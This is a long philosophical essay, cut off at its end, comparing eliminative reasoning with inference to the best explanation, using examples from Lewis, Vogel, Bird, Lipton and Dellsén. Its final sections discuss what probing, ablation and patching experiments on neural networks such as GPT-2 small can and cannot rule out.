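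The Rules of Actuality and Resemblance explain why Henry does not know he is looking at a barn, because the possibility that he is looking at a fake resembles his actual situation, with its many fakes and few real barns. Lewis applies the same two rules to lotteries, where the possibility that a given ticket wins resembles the actual outcome.

On Lewis's account, the Rule of Method lets us ignore rivals without eliminating them only if they are improbable and nobody in the conversation is considering them. The rule permits us to assume that the best explanation is true, so ranking explanations seems to be enough for knowledge. But Lewis says that this permission is very easily overridden, and two of his other rules often override it. In her chair, Ruth gives a tripped fuse a probability of 0.25. This is surely high enough that the Rule of Belief forbids her to ignore it, so she does not yet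 know that the bulb has blown. The Rule of Attention is a bigger problem, because a person cannot compare explanations without thinking about them. Even if Ruth ranks a rival last, she has attended to it and can no longer ignore it.

Lewis accepts a general version of this consequence and says that a clever person would have known more "had he been less imaginative". Piazza and Dolcini (2020), in *Possibilities Regained*, consider this loss of knowledge a problem for his account. Lewis considers an alternative on which we may set aside any possibility that we *could* properly have ignored, even if someone has mentioned it. He rejects it because he wants to explain why sceptical arguments seem irresistible while we are thinking about them. The alternative is better for understanding inquiry, because researchers are supposed to look for rival explanations and should not lose knowledge every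 time they think of a silly one. Lewis says that science is concerned with eliminating possibilities and not with whether anyone "knows".

Lewis also describes two philosophers who discuss far-fetched possibilities of error while walking, yet still know where they are going. He suggests that the part of the mind in charge of the route keeps ignoring the possibilities that the part in charge of the conversation is considering. *Compartmentalized Knowledge* argues that dividing knowledge up like this conflicts with Lewis's central claim that people lose knowledge when they attend to possible errors.

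A more useful part of Lewis's account is that someone can know the same thing better or worse. Lewis looks around his study, does not see Possum the cat, and ignores the possibility that Possum is in a closed desk drawer. In many conversations it would be true to say that he knows the cat is not in the room. If he opened the drawers and looked, he would know it *better*, because his knowledge would be more likely to survive if somebody asked about them. Similarly, eliminating rival explanations might produce better knowledge than ranking them. A scientist who has refuted a rival keeps her knowledge when a critic brings that rival up, while one who has only ignored it may not.

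### Knowing that it is not a mule

The remaining answer is that the sceptic's third claim is false and the father does know that the animals are not painted mules, even while he is thinking about the possibility. It follows G. E. Moore, who held up his hands and said he knew they were there. Moore thought he knew this better than he knew the premises of any sceptical argument. A follower of Moore can reverse the sceptic's argument, starting from the premise that the father knows he is seeing zebras and concluding that he can know they are not painted mules.

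This reverses the conclusion without explaining how the father knows it. *So Was Moore Basically Right* (2025) offers a view inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein, on which all enquiry rests on presuppositions that enquiry did not produce. If knowledge must be something we achieve, we do not know these presuppositions. On this view, the sceptic is right that we do not know them but wrong to think that this discredits the rest of our knowledge.

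Vogel gives a more ordinary answer for the painted mule. The father knows that zoos generally show genuine animals and that disguising a mule would take a lot of trouble for no obvious gain. This background knowledge is evidence against painted mules, even though the animals' appearance is not. Vogel thinks Dretske overlooks this evidence because he considers each piece separately. The father also needs this background knowledge to know that he is looking at zebras. To show this, Vogel imagines someone driving through ranchland in the American West who sees a striped, horse-like animal in a pen. It looks as much like a zebra as the animals in the zoo do, but the driver has no information that makes a zebra likelier than an oddly coloured mule, so it is far from clear that he knows it is a zebra.

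Vogel's standard looks too high, because a small child who points at the animal and says "Zebra!" knows nothing about how zoos work. Vogel replies that a child who cannot draw the inference about painted mules is no counterexample to closure, and that she may know only that the animal looks like a zebra. The second reply is less convincing because it would deny children much of what we normally think they know.

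Vogel's evidence against the painted mule is largely explanatory. The father has observed nothing that contradicts the hypothesis, but he can see that it is a bad explanation, since it requires the zoo to have a strange motive that it leaves unexplained. Stine also considers appealing to the father's general knowledge of zoos and people, but prefers to say that he needs no evidence. Vogel's version is better for telling when a rival has become serious. If the father learned that the zoo had lost its zebras and was short of money, he would have to reconsider, and Vogel's appeal to background evidence explains why.

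Background evidence cannot help us rule out a demon who deceives us about everything, because the demon would have deceived us about that evidence too. In a separate paper, *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (1990), Vogel answers this kind of scepticism by ranking explanations. He compares the ordinary view that physical objects cause our experiences with the hypothesis that a computer produces all of them. To match our experience exactly, the computer must store information that corresponds to the objects we seem to see. Two physical objects cannot be in the same place at once because of what it is to have a location. Nothing similar prevents a computer from assigning the same "location" to two of its records, so the sceptic has to add a special rule to stop it. The ordinary view explains the same experiences without that rule, so it is the better explanation.

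A sceptic can reply that one explanation is only slightly better than the other, or that a simpler explanation need not be truer. But observation cannot eliminate a rival hypothesis on which everything would look exactly as it does. Anyone who thinks we know that we have hands must therefore accept that we can sometimes know a rival is false because it explains worse, that we can set it aside without refuting it, or that we can know about our hands without inference.

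### What "ruling out" means

The disagreement so far comes partly from using "rule out" in different senses. Ruling out a rival may mean having evidence that contradicts it, being able to tell it apart from the truth, or having good reason to disbelieve it. The verdicts on the father's mules and Ruth's fuse show how these senses differ.

| Meaning of "rule out" | Painted mules, seen from the path | Tripped fuse, judged from Ruth's chair | Tripped fuse, after the ceiling light works |
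|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence contradicts the rival | No | No | Yes, if her evidence includes the fact that both lights share a fuse |
| Things would have seemed different if the rival were true | No | No | Yes, if both lights do share a fuse |
| There is good reason to disbelieve the rival | Yes | No | Yes |

If ruling out a rival means having evidence that contradicts it, and knowledge requires ruling out every rival, the sceptic is right. If knowledge requires this only for relevant rivals, a person has to eliminate the fuse but may be able to ignore the mules. Goldman's emphasis on telling things apart has a similar result, because judging that a rival is a worse explanation does not make it look any different. But if good reason to disbelieve a rival is enough to rule it out, ranking explanations can sometimes do so. Ranking does not rule out the fuse while Ruth is in her chair, because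 she lacks good reason to disbelieve an explanation with a probability of 0.25.

The demand for contradictory evidence also depends on what counts as evidence. For Lewis, evidence is the person's experience and memory. Ruth could have had the same experiences and memories if she had been mistaken about the wiring, so on his definition even the ceiling light does not eliminate a tripped fuse. Bird counts more as evidence. As Don Ross (2023) explains in a review of *Knowing Science*, Bird accepts the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows. If Ruth knows that the two lights share a fuse and that one of them works, her evidence does contradict a tripped fuse.

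This makes elimination possible in ordinary life, but it also makes Bird's requirement easier to meet than he needs it to be. Suppose Ruth could come to know, by ranking the explanations, that the bulb is the only fault. That fact would then be part of her evidence, and it contradicts every rival, so she would meet the requirement as soon as she knew it. To exclude ranking, Bird therefore has to require that she had the contradicting evidence before she drew the conclusion, and the claim that knowledge always requires this needs a separate argument.

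### Rivals that could easily have been true

According to Bird's premise Selection, only the listed hypotheses *could* explain the fact. He reads "could" in an everyday sense, so nobody has to refute every possible rival. Bird notes that just before the 2008 American presidential election, it was true to say that John McCain or Barack Obama could win but Ralph Nader could not. A Nader victory was logically possible, but nothing close to the actual course of events led to it.

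The defence relies on the idea of a *safe belief*, which could not easily have been false because it is true in all situations close to the actual one. Bird thinks it too simple to say that a safe belief is always knowledge, but he uses the general idea that knowing something does not require evidence against remote possibilities. Researchers can therefore know that Selection is true without having considered every hypothesis that fits their evidence, so long as those they left out are true only in remote situations. Bird contrasts this with David Papineau's view that researchers need not know Selection, provided they reliably tend to infer the remaining hypothesis once they have refuted the others.

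Safety explains the difference between an ordinary district and the one with fake barns. Henry could not easily have been wrong in the ordinary district, but in the other he could have mistaken a fake barn for a real one a few hundred metres down the road. The example shows that how close a possibility of error is depends on what the world is like, not on what a person can see, so researchers may know that Selection holds without being able to prove it to a critic.

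Laws of nature hold in all nearby situations, so a belief in a true law is safe in Bird's sense even if someone arrived at it by tossing a coin. But a lucky guess is not knowledge. The usual repair is to ask whether the *method* that produced the belief could easily have produced a false one. For Selection, this means asking whether the researchers could easily have drawn up a list that omitted the truth. But the same test applies to ranking. If someone's method of choosing the best explanation could not easily have led her to a falsehood in her circumstances, then by this standard she may know that the explanation is true.

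### Whether ranking can give knowledge

Bird draws the opposite conclusion, though he leaves the general question "for another time". Let H be the best explanation and R an unrefuted rival that we have ranked lower. His argument about the unlovely competitor then has four steps:

1. If we have only ranked R below H, we do not know that R is false.
2. H and R are rivals, so if H is true, R is false.
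3. If we knew that H was true, we could deduce from it, and so come to know, that R was false.
4. Therefore, we do not know that H is true.

Bird does not mention closure, but the third step depends on it. Dretske would reject that step and say that we can know H without knowing that R is false. That would save ranking, but it would also allow an abominable conjunction. A doctor could say that she knows a virus caused an illness, but doesn't know that something else didn't cause it instead. Defenders of ranking do better to keep closure and question the first step.

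The first step is true when a rival is nearly as good as the best explanation. Ruth does not know from her chair whether the fuse has tripped, so she does not know that the bulb is the only fault. The step is also plausible for the stage in the search for the cause of AIDS when doctors suspected a virus but could not exclude some other agent small enough to pass through a filter. Bird notes that such agents are rare. Their rarity gave doctors a reason to discount them, but it was like Ruth's reason for thinking that her lottery ticket has lost, because it did not concern the particular disease they were investigating.

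The father's evidence does not contradict the painted-mule hypothesis, however, so he has only ranked it lower. If Bird's first step holds without exception, the father does not know that the animals are not painted mules, and by closure he does not know that they are zebras. To avoid this, Bird could say that the painted-mule hypothesis is too remote to need refuting, as he does when he defends Selection. But then his argument against ranking fails for remote rivals. Listing a hypothesis does not make it more likely to be true, so if researchers need not refute a remote rival that they left off the list, they should not have to refute an equally remote one that they put on it.

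Bird could reply that his argument concerns the explanations scientists actually investigate, which have already passed a test of plausibility. That would limit the argument to serious rivals, where it is strongest. One could also say that the father sees the zebras and does not infer that they are there, since Bird distinguishes knowledge through perception from knowledge through inference. But the father would have to infer that they are *not painted mules*, just as Harman's passer-by would have to infer that no hidden tubes are keeping Omar alive.

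An explanationist can therefore reject the first step as a general rule. On her view, a rival may be so much worse an explanation that this is good reason to believe it false. If that belief is true and the surroundings are normal, the person knows that the rival is false. Vogel reasons this way about the zoo. The reply requires the preferred explanation to be much better in ways that bear on truth, such as fit with background knowledge, and not just more elegant. Nobody has said exactly how much better it must be.

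A defender of elimination may answer that having good reason to believe a rival false counts as eliminating it. Part of the dispute would then be about what "elimination" means. But Bird says that a refuted hypothesis is inconsistent with the evidence and has a probability of zero. On that stricter meaning, the zoo case is a counterexample to the claim that inferred knowledge always requires elimination, unless one denies that the father knows what is in the pen.

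The stricter standard would also leave some sciences with little knowledge. Ross, an experimental economist and philosopher, says that economists know a few deep things about the structure of their subject and apply them to case after case. In each case, the most they can do is infer the best explanation. Bird can say that their conclusions are reasonable preferences, not knowledge. But he thinks that only knowledge can serve as evidence, so economists could not then use those conclusions as evidence in their next study, however much better they were than the alternatives.

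## Rivals nobody has thought of

Bird allows researchers to leave an explanation off their list if it is true only in remote situations. But they cannot judge how remote an explanation is if none of them has thought of it. Van Fraassen based an objection to inference to the best explanation on this difficulty in 1989. People can choose only among hypotheses that somebody has proposed, so their choice may be "the best of a bad lot", a phrase Dellsén quotes. If every hypothesis on the list is false, they will choose a false one no matter how well they judge explanations.

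Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, restates the objection as an argument from two premises. The *ranking premise* is that scientists reliably rank more probable theories above less probable ones, but learn from this only which of their theories is most probable. The *no-privilege premise* is that they have no reason to think their way of coming up with theories makes it likely that a true one is among them. It seems to follow that scientists never have good reason to believe their best theory. Lipton compares believing that theory to expecting a runner to win Olympic gold just because nobody in Britain runs the mile faster.

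Van Fraassen's objection would disappear if scientists knew every possible theory, unlike the more familiar worry that several theories may fit all possible evidence equally well.

### Elimination from an incomplete list

Elimination is no safer than ranking if the true explanation is missing from the list, because the one hypothesis left after refuting the others will be false. The mistake may even be worse, because someone who trusts the premises of a Holmesian inference gives the remaining hypothesis a probability of 1, whereas someone who ranks explanations can still doubt the best one.

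McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, argues that defenders of elimination have never properly justified the list of hypotheses they start from. Observations rule out the hypotheses that contradict them but leave every other logically possible hypothesis open. McCoy discusses Einstein's equations relating gravity to matter, which Norton reconstructs as the result of elimination from a class of possible equations. All the equations in this class make a certain measure of the curvature of space and time proportional to the matter and energy present. Einstein required the equations to hold in every system of coordinates, to agree with Newton's theory where that theory works, and to conserve energy and momentum. Only one candidate met all these requirements. Norton thinks most of these requirements rested on experience, but experience did not show in the same way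 that the right equation belonged to the class.

Semmelweis's handwashing test partly avoided this problem, because it excluded causes that nobody had named. But it did not exclude unnamed alternatives to his claim about what was on the students' hands, and he had not considered bacteria.

### Three theories of heredity

Van Fraassen's objection would not be very troubling if it showed only that a list of explanations might be incomplete, since any non-deductive inference might go wrong. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists' lists often have been incomplete. He calls this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*, and some of his main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity.

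Darwin proposed that all parts of the body give off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Francis Galton thought that most hereditary material passes down the generations without coming from the parents' bodies in this way. August Weismann held that the material is divided up as an embryo grows, so that each kind of cell keeps only the part it needs. As Dellsén notes, all three theories were false, and arguably none explains heredity as well as the theory that chromosomes carry the hereditary material. Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton formulated that theory only in the early twentieth century. Darwin could have compared his theory with every rival he knew of, or refuted them all, without getting any closer to the chromosome theory.

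These failures show that a capable scientist can search sincerely and still miss a better explanation, and that comparing the known explanations may give no sign that one is missing. But they are too few, and too confined to one young field, to show how often scientists overlook the truth.

### Whether good judges need good theories

Lipton has two main replies. The first is that scientists do not need a complete list of rivals, because either a theory or its denial must be true. For example, either all planets move in ellipses or some do not. If scientists can reliably rank any two hypotheses, they can rank a theory against its denial and so tell whether the theory is more likely to be true than false.

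The denial of a theory is a catch-all hypothesis, so its probability depends partly on theories that nobody has formulated. Van Fraassen can therefore grant that scientists are good at ranking the theories they have worked out without granting that they can rank a theory against its denial. Lipton doubts that the two abilities are separable. He points out that if T2 ranks above its rival T1, the denial of T1 must also rank above T1, because T2 implies that denial. This is correct, but it can only count against T1. To show that T1 is more probable than its denial, scientists would have to compare some theory with that denial, and van Fraassen need not grant that they can.

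Lipton's other reply is that scientists use background theories to rank new ones. They rely on them to interpret their instruments, describe their data and judge how plausible a new theory is before they test it. If most of these background theories were badly wrong, scientists would often rank false theories above true ones. So if their rankings are highly reliable, most of their background theories must be at least approximately true. Those theories were once new, and earlier scientists had to think of them and choose them from a list. The truth must therefore have been on the list fairly often, which contradicts the no-privilege premise. A critic could avoid the contradiction by denying that scientists rank theories reliably, but he would then have to rely on a general scepticism about induction, and the objection was interesting because it seemed not to need that.

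Van Fraassen could respond by appealing to *relative* reliability. Dellsén compares scientists to a logician who never makes a mistake in deduction but sometimes starts from false premises. Her reasoning is reliable relative to her premises, even when her conclusions are false. Similarly, scientists may be good at judging which theory the evidence favours given their background theories, even if those background theories are false.

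In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift. Geologists preferred the view that continents stay in place, partly because the geophysics of the time implied that they could not move as fast as Wegener's theory required. Given that geophysics, geologists ranked the two theories correctly. By the late 1950s geophysicists had abandoned the assumptions that counted against Wegener, and an equally competent ranking now put drift first.

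Dellsén's distinction removes the contradiction that Lipton found. *The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti‐realism* (2008) also defends the objection against Lipton's charge of inconsistency. In the Wegener case, the better theory was on the list and geologists ranked it second, so the case is not an example of a bad lot. But it shows how a bad lot can cause later errors. If scientists accept a false theory because nobody has thought of the true one, the false theory becomes part of the background and can lead their successors to reject a true theory that somebody has thought of.

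### Asking for less, or for a good enough explanation

Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* contrasts replies that reject the objection, as Lipton's do, with "revisionary" replies that change the rule of inference. One reason to change the rule is a problem Dellsén points out in *Explanatory Rivals and the Ultimate Argument*. A rule that tells people to infer the best explanation they have thought of seems to permit an awful one when they have thought of nothing better, but telling them to infer the best of all possible explanations seems to require them to know every theory.

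The most modest repair is to conclude only that the best explanation is more probable, or closer to the truth, than its known rivals. As the global warming example showed, people who have to act on a theory need to know more than that. Lipton observes that researchers also need to know how likely their best theory is to be true, for instance to decide whether to develop it or look for a better one.

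Another repair is to infer the best explanation only if it is also "good enough". This phrase came up earlier as an answer to cases with too many plausible rivals, but here the problem is rivals nobody has considered. The obvious interpretation is that an explanation must reach some minimum level of loveliness, or overall explanatory virtue. Dellsén raises three objections to this interpretation in *Explanatory Consolidation*.

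He doubts that scientists could measure the level. They can say that one model of the solar system is more parsimonious than another, but a single threshold for all theories would require them to rate the parsimony of those models on the same scale as, for example, the law of supply and demand.

He also finds that scientists do not behave as if there were such a threshold. Between 1815 and 1818 Fresnel developed a wave theory of light. It explained how light bends around the edges of objects, and it correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow. Newton's older particle theory could not explain the spot. Physicists had accepted Newton's theory, so they must have thought it good enough, and by 1819 Fresnel's was clearly better. By the threshold rule they should have accepted Fresnel's theory at once. Yet David Brewster, a leading British physicist, admitted that it was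 the better theory and still wanted to use it "only as a temporary auxiliary".

Dellsén's remaining objection is about where to set the threshold. If only the best possible explanation can reach it, comparing explanations becomes pointless. If it is lower, an explanation can pass while a better one remains undiscovered, which is the problem the threshold was meant to solve.

A defender could answer the objection from Fresnel by letting the threshold rise. When a better theory replaces one that everybody had accepted, scientists learn that their standard was too low. This response is sensible, but it concedes Dellsén's main point. Physicists became more cautious after Fresnel's success because it reminded them how easily they could overlook a theory, and they could not have learned that from how well his own theory explained the bright spot.

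### Waiting and searching

Dellsén's proposal adds a third stage to Lipton's two. Scientists adopt the best available explanation as a working hypothesis and accept it only after a period of *explanatory consolidation*, in which they try to find out why it is the best they have. Either no better hypothesis is possible (the *optimistic explanation*), or there is a better one that nobody has formulated yet (the *pessimistic explanation*). Exactly one of these must be true, so scientists who compare them cannot face another bad lot.

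Two kinds of information can gradually favour the optimistic explanation. One is new evidence that the hypothesis explains. After astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the eclipse of 1919, any rival to general relativity had to explain that bending as well as everything else the theory explained. This made it less plausible that anyone could construct such a rival. The other is a record of failed searches. If a better explanation existed, someone looking hard for it would probably find it eventually, so each failure counts slightly against the pessimistic explanation.

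Sometimes nearly all the support for a theory is of one kind. Several philosophers think that Jean Perrin's experiments supported the existence of atoms so strongly that there was little need to search for rivals. String theory, which aims to describe all the fundamental forces of physics, is the opposite case. Physicists cannot currently test its distinctive claims, so its defenders point to the lack of serious alternatives. In everyday life, people often don't need a long search for rivals. For example, someone who comes home to a broken lock and missing valuables can reasonably conclude that there was a burglary.

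Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, also holds that we may infer the best explanation only fairly late in an inquiry, once we have justified beliefs about all the *easily available* ones. This requires less than Dellsén's comparison with every possible explanation, but the truth may still be hard to find, as chromosomes were for Darwin.

Fresnel's theory is Dellsén's main example of successful consolidation. Most leading physicists accepted it in the late 1820s and early 1830s, and nearly all had by the early 1840s. But a better theory was possible all along. James Clerk Maxwell developed one later in the century, when he described light as an electromagnetic wave, and Einstein's work changed the theory of light again. So physicists who had every reason to favour the optimistic explanation would have been wrong. Dellsén can reply that later theories kept Fresnel's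 in a modified form, and that consolidation needs to support only approximate truth. This is a reasonable defence of what the physicists believed, but years of good evidence and fruitless searching still do not guarantee that the list of rivals was complete.

### The no-alternatives argument

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that under certain assumptions a failed search makes a theory more probable. They use four variables, here with slightly simplified labels:

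- *T* is the statement that the theory is *empirically adequate*, which means that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- *F* is the statement that scientists have looked for an alternative and not found one.
- *Y* is the number of alternatives there are to find. An alternative must satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments.
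- *D* is how difficult an alternative would be to find, given the problem, the scientists' ability and their resources.

A theory about particles does not predict whether physicists will think of another theory, so their failure to find one cannot support the theory in the usual way. The support is indirect and depends on how many alternatives exist. If there are few, scientists are more likely to find none, and the theory they already have is more likely to be right.

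The proof needs two independence assumptions. Once we know how many alternatives there are, learning that nobody has found one must not change the probability of T:

Pr(T | Y and F) = Pr(T | Y).

Also, D must be independent of Y, so that learning how difficult the search is tells us nothing about how many alternatives exist. The other assumptions concern direction. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely. More alternatives also never make T more probable. Finally, there must be at least two possible values of Y between which both the chance of failure and the probability of T really do differ. It follows that

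Pr(T | F) > Pr(T).

The result holds even for someone who thinks that there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as she is not certain of it.

How much a failed search for alternatives raises a theory's probability depends on how likely the search was to find them. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or several. If it has none, the probability that it is empirically adequate is 0.9, and if it has several, 0.2. Its overall probability before the search is then 0.55. The table shows its probability after a failed search, for different chances that scientists miss alternatives that exist.

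| Search | Chance of finding none if there are several | Probability of T before | Probability of T after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able scientists, manageable problem | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Little effort, or a very hard problem | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

In practice nobody knows exactly how difficult the search was. If each row is equally likely to describe it, a failed search raises the probability of T from 0.55 to about 0.65. But it also raises the probability that the search was of the ineffective kind from 0.50 to about 0.61, a slightly larger increase. Dawid and colleagues warn that failing to find a rival may, as here, support the theory less than it supports the view that the problem is too hard for present-day science.

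The independence assumptions are also questionable. The constraints that make alternatives hard to find may also make them few, in which case D and Y are not independent. In *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, Herzberg (2014) points out this assumption and proves a more general version of the theorem. Scientists who are poor at finding alternatives may also have been poor at finding the right theory. A failed search would then be a sign of their limited ability, and so a reason to trust their theory *less*. Dawid and colleagues rule this out by assuming that D does not directly influence T.

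van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it can persuade only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without new data about its subject. The proof's conclusion is also limited, because Dawid and colleagues count theories that make the same predictions as one theory. Otherwise it would be easy to invent endless alternatives. Two versions of quantum mechanics with different accounts of what happens between measurements therefore do not count as rivals if their predictions agree. A failed search for alternatives gives no reason to believe one account over the other, though someone who wants to know the true explanation may care which is right.

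### How large the catch-all should be

Scientists can use a failed search for alternatives to judge how probable their theory is only if they already have some idea of how many alternatives to expect. Tushar Menon has argued that the no-alternatives argument makes a significant difference only if one chooses implausible starting probabilities for the number of alternatives. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field.

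Dawid and colleagues suggest using a field's record to judge whether a theory is likely to have many alternatives. It is hard to find a theory that correctly predicts new data rather than just fitting the old. If scientists in a research programme have done this repeatedly, there were probably few alternatives each time, because with many to choose from they would often have picked a wrong one. When the same programme produces another similar theory, scientists can expect it to have few alternatives too. Dawid and colleagues admit that this argument is still informal.

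It draws on the same sort of evidence as Stanford's argument, and the two need not conflict. A biologist in 1890 who looked back at theories of heredity had reason to leave a good deal of probability for explanations nobody had thought of, more than particle physicists had reason to leave before the discovery of the Higgs boson. The physicists were confident that no alternative to the general mechanism behind the particle could account for their data, but they were less confident in any particular version of it. A scientist who states her theory broadly can therefore set aside less probability, because her claim already includes many of the unknown versions that would belong to the catch-all if she proposed a specific one.

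McCoy thinks that such evidence about the research process can also justify the starting list in an elimination. If so, defenders of Selection can do more than hope that the rivals they missed are remote. Suppose two research teams draw up the same list, which happens to contain the truth, and refute the same hypotheses. One team wrote down the first five explanations it thought of, while the other spent years looking for a sixth. The first team could easily have stopped before it reached the true explanation, so its true belief that the list is complete owes a lot to luck. If the second team's search would probably have found any serious rival, its belief depends much less on luck and has a better claim to be knowledge.

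## What experiments inside a neural network can rule out

Interpretability researchers have one advantage over Semmelweis. They can apply Mill's method of difference with almost perfect control, by changing a single activation, keeping everything else the same and running the network again. The uncertainty comes when they infer from the result which algorithm the network runs. Each kind of experiment rules out some explanations of the network's behaviour and leaves others, some of which are easy to miss.

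### Probing

*Probing* means training a separate classifier to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. In the network that adds two-digit numbers, researchers could record the activations at one layer for several thousand sums and train a classifier to predict from them whether the units digits add up to ten or more. If the classifier succeeds on sums outside its training data, this rules out the hypothesis that the layer contains no information about the carry.

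If a probe, which is a simple classifier, can read the carry from one layer of a network that does addition, the network may still be looking up its answers in a stored table. It would have to distinguish one sum from another to do that, and the classifier could work out the carry from that information. Even if the network does carry, the information at that layer may have no effect on the answer. A failed probe also rules out little, because a simple classifier can miss information that a more complicated one would find.

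### Networks with random weights

Before asking whether a network uses some information, researchers can check whether that information comes from training. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signals significantly predicted the emotions in the pictures. The neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

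*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a preprint that names no journal or conference, collects similar results about neural networks. Several widely used methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The preprint proposes treating the random network as a *null hypothesis*, the dull explanation that researchers should try to eliminate before they consider a more interesting one. They apply their method to the trained network and to B random copies of it, and compute

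p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

A small p-value means that random networks seldom do as well as the trained one. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

One test used probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

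These probes were right about what the activations contained, because random layers scramble a sentence without erasing it, and much of the information in its words survives. But it would be a mistake to infer that BERT had learned to compute that information. A third test, on the small model Pythia-160m, rejected the null hypothesis. A probe on the vectors that represent place names before the first layer already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The last few trained layers did clearly better than random ones, so training had added something, but much of the apparent map was already in the vectors before the first layer.

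Beating random networks is an easy test to pass, and ruling out a different rival explanation may require a different comparison. For example, randomizing a single block of the network tests whether the result depends on what that block learned.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers have to intervene in a network to find out whether it uses the information that a probe detects. The crudest intervention is *ablation*, which removes or overwrites part of the network. If the adding network makes mistakes after an ablation, the ablated units affected its answers. But those units could have been holding the carry, holding part of the table, or supplying something that every calculation in the network needs.

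The mistakes may also come from the ablation itself. Setting an activation to zero is an arbitrary choice, and later parts of the network may depend on its usual value. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zeros gave noisy results and used the average over similar inputs instead. But an average can also be a value the unit never takes. For example, if a unit's activation is always 1 or −1, its average may be 0.

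*Patching* copies an activation from one run of a network into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers store one component's activation during that run, then insert it while running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", they can rule out the hypothesis that the component carries nothing relevant to the answer. The result does not show whether the component carries the city itself or only the landmark's identity, from which later layers retrieve the city. The network also may never produce the copied activation together with the other activations in the second run, even though it produced the copied one in the first.

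### How GPT-2 small completes a sentence

Wang and colleagues combined these methods to study GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with twelve attention heads in each of its twelve layers. They gave it unfinished sentences to complete. One was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They proposed that the network finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

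Their circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, three of which carry out the main steps. *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on its earlier position. *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for the subject of the sentence, use this signal to make the *name mover heads* ignore "John". The name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

They found the circuit by working backwards from the output. One head at a time, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a sentence with three unrelated names, and looked for the heads where this changed the result most. Then they searched for the heads that influenced those. They also tested whether the heads did what their labels suggest. When they simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among its five strongest outputs more than 95 per cent of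 the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

To test the whole circuit, they measured the network's lead for the correct name, which is its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it converts the scores into probabilities. The average lead was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

| Test | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit do as well as the whole network when all other heads are ablated? | The lead fell by 0.46, or 13 per cent |
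| Completeness | Do the circuit and the whole network still perform alike after losing the same heads? | Yes, for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09 |
| Minimality | Does every head in the circuit make a difference? | Yes, by at least 1 per cent of the original lead, once certain other heads are gone |

Passing the faithfulness test rules out heavy dependence on heads outside the circuit. It does not show that the circuit is the right one, since a version with fewer heads did about as well. The completeness test checks for missing parts, and in the worst case the gap between the circuit and the full model was almost as large as the whole effect. The heads involved in that case came from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what those heads had in common.

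They had already found one reason a circuit can look complete when it is not. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the lead fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads started copying the name. They added eight of these *backup name mover heads* to the circuit. A researcher who had begun with this ablation might have concluded that the name movers did nothing. The prediction that ablating an important head will worsen the output depends on the auxiliary assumption that nothing will compensate for its loss, so an ablation without effect does not refute the claim that the head normally contributes to the output.

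Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 preprint from Google DeepMind, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested language models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, another still compensated. Dropout may have contributed to the backups in GPT-2, but networks can develop such compensation without it.

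The proposed algorithm also led to the correct prediction that repeating both names would confuse the network, because the algorithm relies on spotting the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the network ranked the wrong name higher in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. But with both names repeated, discarding every repeated name would leave none to output. The network still ranked the correct name higher about three times out of four, so something beyond the three steps must be helping it.

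Later researchers have built on the circuit, but its limits have also become clearer. The tests addressed why the network ranks "Mary" above "John", not why it predicts a name at all. The difference is like that between asking why more women died in one of Semmelweis's wards and asking why women get childbed fever. In 99.3 per cent of cases the network ranked the correct name above the other, but it gave the correct name an average probability of only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a preprint that uses the same task to study the network's mistakes, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues also left open the role of the *MLP blocks*, the blocks of ordinary units that alternate with the attention layers. When they ablated all of these blocks after the first, the network failed.

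The circuit is now so well known that an AI system that appears to rediscover it may only be repeating published descriptions. Its answer is therefore weak evidence for the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), another preprint, includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

### Pathways that are normally inactive

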